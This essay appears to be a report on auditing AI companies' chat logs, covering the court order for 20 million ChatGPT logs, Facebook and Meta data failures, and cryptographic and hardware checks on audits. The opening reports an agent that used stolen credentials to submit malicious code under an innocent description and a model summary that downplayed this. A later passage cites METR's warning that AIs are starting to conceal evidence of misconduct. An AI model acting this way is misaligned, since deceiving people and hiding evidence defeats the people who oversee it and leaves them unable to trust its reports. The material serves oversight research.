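The investigators also had far too much text to read in the time available, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts, at an estimated cost of $400,000, although one of those models had played a small part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The model's summary of the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and when the investigators asked again, another instance's response suggested that the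 first summary might have been too harsh. An auditor with the right to read everything may still see mostly what a model included in its summaries, so auditors should spend some of their time reading transcripts picked at random.

These transcripts came from an internal test, so OpenAI could show them without exposing its users. That may be why outsiders have read agents' transcripts before they have read people's chats.

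### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

A court ordered the largest disclosure of chat logs to outsiders, over OpenAI's objections. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The newspaper and its fellow plaintiffs asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to see how often the assistant reproduced their work for real users. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and the plaintiffs accepted that number.

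In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI proposed instead that it would search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this on November 7 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. On December 2 she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026.

OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, the order would expose 20 million conversations to find fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. OpenAI also objected to producing entire conversations. In a similar case, music publishers had obtained about five million records from Anthropic, but each contained only a single prompt and its reply. A whole conversation reveals more, and the users were not parties to the lawsuit.

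The judges replied that conversations without copied articles were relevant too, because OpenAI claims its use of the articles is fair, and the plaintiffs are entitled to see what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT. They accepted that users have a privacy interest but considered it adequately protected, because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI holds, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricts who may see the logs. Judge Stein added that the chats differed from secretly recorded phone calls because users had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

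He added that the law didn't require the court to choose the least intrusive way of getting the evidence. Under the GDPR's necessity test, whether a less intrusive way existed would be a central question, and OpenAI's proposal to search the logs itself would have been a strong candidate. But the plaintiffs had a fair reply, which was that the proposal would have let OpenAI decide which evidence against it was relevant.

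The protective order probably matters more to users than the redaction. If the software left an identifying detail in only one conversation in 1,000, that would still be 20,000 conversations. Lawyers who break a protective order risk serious penalties, which should deter them from looking anyone up, but an order can't stop a hacker. People will read few of the conversations anyway, because reading them all at a minute each would take one person about 167 working years.

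The sample would be unusually useful to an auditor. It is 80 times as large as each sample in Anthropic's pilot, and has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of conduct that occurs once in about seven million conversations. The plaintiffs chose their own experts, and OpenAI can't withhold the sample because it dislikes their conclusions. But the protective order restricts use of the logs to the lawsuit, so an expert who noticed ChatGPT flattering people into bad decisions couldn't report it separately. The newest conversations date from November 2024, so they provide little evidence about the models people use now.

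Getting evidence through a lawsuit is also slow. Judge Stein's ruling came just over two years after the complaint. The plaintiffs needed a legal claim to which the logs were relevant, and a researcher who only suspects that an assistant is breaking its maker's rules usually doesn't have one.

### The White House deadlines

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

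The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The requirements, as reported, don't mention users' conversations. An auditor of internal controls might check that a company restricts who can open a chat and records each time someone does, without learning anything about how the assistant behaved.

A company could probably meet both deadlines without running any outsider's questions on its logs. An auditor who wants more will have to get it into the contract. The useful terms are fairly modest: the right to run questions on a random sample of the logs, to read a few hundred redacted transcripts on the company's premises, and to publish the resulting counts even if the company dislikes them.

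## Checking that the logs and results are genuine

An auditor who receives only counts and descriptions has to trust work they couldn't watch. The company extracts the conversations, runs the analysis and approves the results, and something can go wrong at each stage:

- Honest error: someone makes a mistake in the extraction, and part of the traffic drops out.
- Narrow extraction: the company supplies the records it agreed to supply, but the agreed definition misses the ones that matter.
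- Changed behavior: the assistant, or the filters around it, work differently from usual during the period under study.
- Selective approval: the company holds back unwelcome results, or repeats the analysis until it gets a better one.

The best-documented precedents come from Facebook and its owner, Meta.

### Half of Facebook's American users

Social Science One, a consortium founded in 2018, gave researchers data on how people used web links on Facebook. The researchers worked with the data for about two years without knowing that it left out roughly half of Facebook's US users. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the data covered only people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings.

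Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the gap by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published on its most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Facebook called the omission an accident, apologised, and said a corrected version would take weeks. Researchers said they had lost months of work, and one apparently suspected sabotage.

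The error is unlikely to have been sabotage, because it made Facebook look worse. In an addendum to their study *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) report that fake news received 10% of clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data.

There had also been a warning sign when the researchers applied Facebook's filter to an independent panel run by the measurement firm Nielsen and got 7%. They published this gap weeks before Facebook's announcement, but other differences between the datasets, such as mobile and desktop use, could have explained it.

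The filter is an example of narrow extraction, because Facebook included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. Across all links, fake news made up 2.5% of clicks in the Nielsen panel, so the filter nearly tripled its share. An AI company could similarly distort an audit by supplying only conversations that users had rated.

### A news feed that changed during the study

According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, outside academics chose the questions for Meta's studies of the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it couldn't censor the findings.

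One experiment, from September 24 to December 23, 2020, compared Facebook's usual algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. According to results published in *Science* in 2023, the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content.

But Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the algorithm around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a separate Facebook dataset that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). If that reduction applied during the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, the usual algorithm would have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, rather than 41%. This estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

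The emergency changes were public knowledge, and Bagchi and colleagues noticed that they overlapped with the experiment. Meta said it had been forthcoming with the researchers. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the changes were not widely discussed among the researchers, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The original researchers replied that they had compared the feeds as they were at the time, and stood by their conclusions. The editor of *Science* thought no correction was needed but published an editorial to inform readers of the concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

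Meta said its purpose was to limit election misinformation, and nothing in these accounts shows that it wanted to influence the study. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, but Meta was not required to register changes to its algorithm.

An AI company can change a system prompt or a safety filter just as easily. Auditors should therefore ask for a dated list of such changes and, where possible, use conversations from before the company knew about the audit. Anthropic's pilot used conversations that took place after the pilot began, when the company already knew that studies were coming. There is no sign that the company changed Claude's behavior for them, but using older conversations would have ruled this out.

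### Deleting what regulators would find

A third case was deliberate. In 2024 Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of advertisements on its platforms. According to internal documents described in a Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. One aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

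The searches soon found almost nothing, and a prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement. Meta added the method to a playbook for other countries. Its spokesman said the method was not misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals helped some users, but the library was no longer a fair sample of the advertisements nobody had searched for.

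An AI company that knew an auditor's questions could do something similar. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use cryptography to certify a model without revealing it. By tailoring the training data to a known test, they produced a model that scored over 99% on the test and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. Six of the nine published systems they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They recommend that auditors use test data independent of the model and its training data, and collect fresh data for each audit.

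Old conversations give the auditor some protection, because the company can't go back and improve the replies. But if the auditor asks the same questions next year, the company will have had a year to train the assistant on them.

### Choosing among results

Selective approval can distort an audit even if every released figure is correct. Suppose a sample should contain ten cases of some conduct on average. The company draws five samples, analyzes each and releases only the lowest count. That count will average about 6.5, which understates the problem by about a third.

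The auditor can prevent selective reporting by agreeing in advance on the list of results and requiring a record of every run, including failed ones. When the company withholds something, the report should mark where and explain why. METR checked part of this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It compared the full report with the public version and confirmed that Anthropic had marked all its redactions where they occurred.

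### Comparing the logs with other records

The easiest way to check for missing conversations is to compare the logs with totals that the company keeps for other reasons. Customers pay for API use by the token, so the token counts in the billing records should match those in the logs. For free users, the auditor can use the servers' traffic totals. A company that wanted to hide conversations would then have to falsify records in two systems, often run by different departments.

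The auditor should compare the totals by day, country, model version and type of account, since a gap in one small group can go unnoticed in the overall figure. This breakdown would probably have revealed that half of Facebook's American users were missing from the data.

Totals are too crude to catch small omissions. If two systems normally disagree by 0.1%, 500,000 conversations out of 500 million could be missing without anyone noticing. Totals also can't show whether someone has edited the text.

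### Fixing the records before the auditor chooses

A cryptographic commitment makes later editing detectable. The company's software combines each conversation with a secret random number and turns the result into a short code called a hash. Changing even a comma in the conversation would produce a different hash. The software then combines the hashes in pairs, and those results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole collection. The company publishes that final hash before the auditor picks a sample.

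When the auditor asks for a particular conversation, the company must supply its text, its random number and the intermediate codes that connect the conversation to the published code. If there are 500 million conversations, 29 intermediate codes are enough for each one requested.

A commitment doesn't show that the records were complete or accurate when the company committed to them. Daily commitments help, because the company would have to decide what to hide before it knew which days or questions the auditor would choose. They also limit tampering by the AI. In October 2026, METR warned in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AIs are starting to conceal evidence of misconduct, and said companies should protect their logging tools as security-critical infrastructure.

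Chats are harder to protect against undetected changes than ordinary logs because users delete them, edit earlier messages and ask for new replies. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles these changes. Each edited prompt or regenerated reply starts a new branch, and when a conversation is deleted, a marker replaces its code. The user's device and the company's server both sign a code that covers the whole account. The user's devices compare their signed codes, so the server risks discovery if it shows a phone and a laptop different histories. In a test with 21 KB of text, the system increased storage by 0.9%.

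According to Xing and colleagues, users of today's platforms have no reliable way to verify what a model wrote and when. Their system would help, but the company usually writes the app that would sign for the user. The company could also create fake accounts and sign for both sides.

A company can also cheat when it answers the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers an auditor who tests whether a model treats two groups equally. With 400 test cases split evenly between the groups, the company can hide a one-point gap by changing two answers. In the paper's solution, the company commits to answers for a much larger set of cases. The auditor then retrieves some of those answers through an encrypted procedure that hides the selection from the company.

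The company now has to change answers throughout the larger set to be confident of passing. In experiments on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the auditor's chance of catching the manipulation. The gain depends on how cautious the company is, because a company willing to risk failing can change fewer answers.

### Proof of which program ran

Trusted hardware can show that the company ran the agreed analysis. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) loaded a model, the audit program and the test questions into a sealed environment. The hardware then signed a statement linking the hashes of all three to the result. An outsider can compile the published code and check that its hash matches the signed one, provided the code always compiles to exactly the same program. Google uses such reproducible builds in its system for analysing AI use, according to its slides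 for a USENIX conference in 2026.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues was slow and expensive. A small Llama model running inside the sealed environment produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. In the sealed environment, an audit of 250,000 conversations that needed 1,000 tokens for each would cost about $14,500 and occupy one machine for more than four years. The researchers expect sealed graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times that of ordinary ones.

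The signed statement covers only the data that entered the sealed environment. If the company removed the worst conversations first, the hardware would correctly certify an analysis of what was left. The program therefore needs to check its input against an earlier commitment, and the signed statement needs to include that check.

A log could also name the wrong model, since a company might save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary user and afterwards demands cryptographic proof of how the company produced the replies. If the company cheats on a tenth of requests and the test detects only 1% of those cases, about 3,000 requests would still give the auditor a 95% chance of catching the company. This works only if the company can't recognise the auditor's requests when they arrive.

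### Second analysts, staff and fines

A second team can repeat the analysis with its own software and a different judge model. This would catch many programming errors and some of the judge's biases, but if both teams receive the same faulty extract, their results will share its errors. Any team that analysed the Social Science One data, even correctly, would have missed the same users. The second team should write its own extraction code or compare the results with data from another source, as Allen and colleagues did.

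Staff can explain things that the data don't show, such as why someone added a filter the week before an audit. For its 2025 review, METR had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions that the review depended on, interviewed key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers. Employees may also be afraid to speak or may not know about a problem, and interviews would probably not have revealed Facebook's omission before Giglietto found it. In the Ad Library case, however, the evidence of intent came from internal documents.

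Penalties affect whether cheating is worth the risk. Suppose hiding a bad result would be worth $10 million to a company, and the auditor has a one-in-five chance of discovering it. A fine would have to exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser, according to Carrier Management. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

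### Two thousand planted conversations

To detect doctored answers, an auditor needs knowledge that the company lacks. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) makes this point formally. The auditor can get such knowledge by using the assistant through ordinary accounts and keeping copies of the conversations.

Suppose the auditor holds 2,000 such conversations and the company says it samples 5% of its traffic at random. About 100 should appear in the sample. The standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 10, so 95% of random samples would contain roughly 80 to 120. If only 70 appeared, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because fewer than 1 in 1,000 random samples would contain 70 or fewer.

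Before accusing anyone, the auditor has to rule out innocent reasons for the missing conversations. The company may have excluded attachments, or accounts with a certain privacy setting. It may also have sampled accounts rather than individual conversations. If the 2,000 conversations came from 20 accounts and the company sampled 5% of accounts, there would be a 36% chance that none of the conversations appeared in the sample.

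Auditors can test whether the company removed embarrassing conversations by planting two kinds, such as 1,000 routine conversations and 1,000 in which the assistant gave in to the user without good reason. A 5% random sample should contain about 50 of each. If it contained 48 of the routine ones and 22 of the others, a general fault in the extraction would probably not explain the difference.

The company might recognise the planted conversations, for example because many accounts share a payment card or the messages follow a template. It could then remove only real ones. Small omissions are also hard to detect this way. A 5% shortfall would be only five conversations out of 100, which could easily happen by chance, and the auditor would need to plant about 60,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

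A better way of drawing the sample would remove chance from it. The company first commits to all its conversations. Someone independent then publishes a random number, and a fixed formula combines it with each conversation's code to decide whether that conversation is in the sample. The auditor can apply the formula to the 2,000 planted conversations to learn exactly which ones should appear. If 103 should appear and the company produces 102, the auditor knows which one is missing and can demand an explanation.

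### Why group results make this hard

Anthropic Insights doesn't let an auditor count planted conversations, because it releases only descriptions and totals for groups. According to Anthropic's privacy page, each finding must also represent "a meaningful diversity of users". If 100 planted conversations came from a few accounts, the system would withhold any group made up only of them. If they joined larger groups, the auditor couldn't tell whether a total such as 4,312 included them. Differential privacy would make counting them even harder.

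The auditor could plant conversations distinctive enough to form a recognisable group, but this is close to the CLIOPATRA attack, and a system where it worked would probably be vulnerable to attackers too.

The company would therefore have to build in a separate check:

1. Each user's app receives a signed receipt when a conversation is saved.
2. The company commits to the full collection, and the public random number determines the sample.
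3. The analysis program checks that it has received every conversation in that sample, and trusted hardware signs the result of the check.
4. Anyone who holds a receipt can ask for proof that their own conversation was in the sample or outside it.

The proofs would reveal nothing about other people's conversations. But they could show an attacker which of their planted chats had entered the sample, so the company might give the proofs only to the auditor, after finalizing the results. The company would also need to mark legitimately excluded chats, such as deleted ones, so that the auditor could count them.

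### Usage reports without corroboration

Researchers make the same complaint about AI companies' reports on how people use their products. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, the collection of donated conversations meant to provide such a source.

Anthropic's pilot answers part of the complaint. Outsiders chose the questions and Anthropic published the group results, so critics can no longer say that the company publishes only answers to its own questions. But Anthropic drew the samples itself, and although nothing suggests that it did so dishonestly, the researchers could not independently confirm that they had received random samples of the eligible traffic.

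The Google system that Lagzdin and Ramage describe addresses a different part of the problem. Outsiders can verify which computations its servers run, but this doesn't prove that every eligible phone's upload reached the analysis.

The AI Observatory's conversations come from only about 5,000 users over three years, too few to check any one company's figures closely. A panel of people who donated their complete histories with one assistant would be closer to the Nielsen panel. If panel members also kept receipts, they could check whether the company's sample included the conversations it should.
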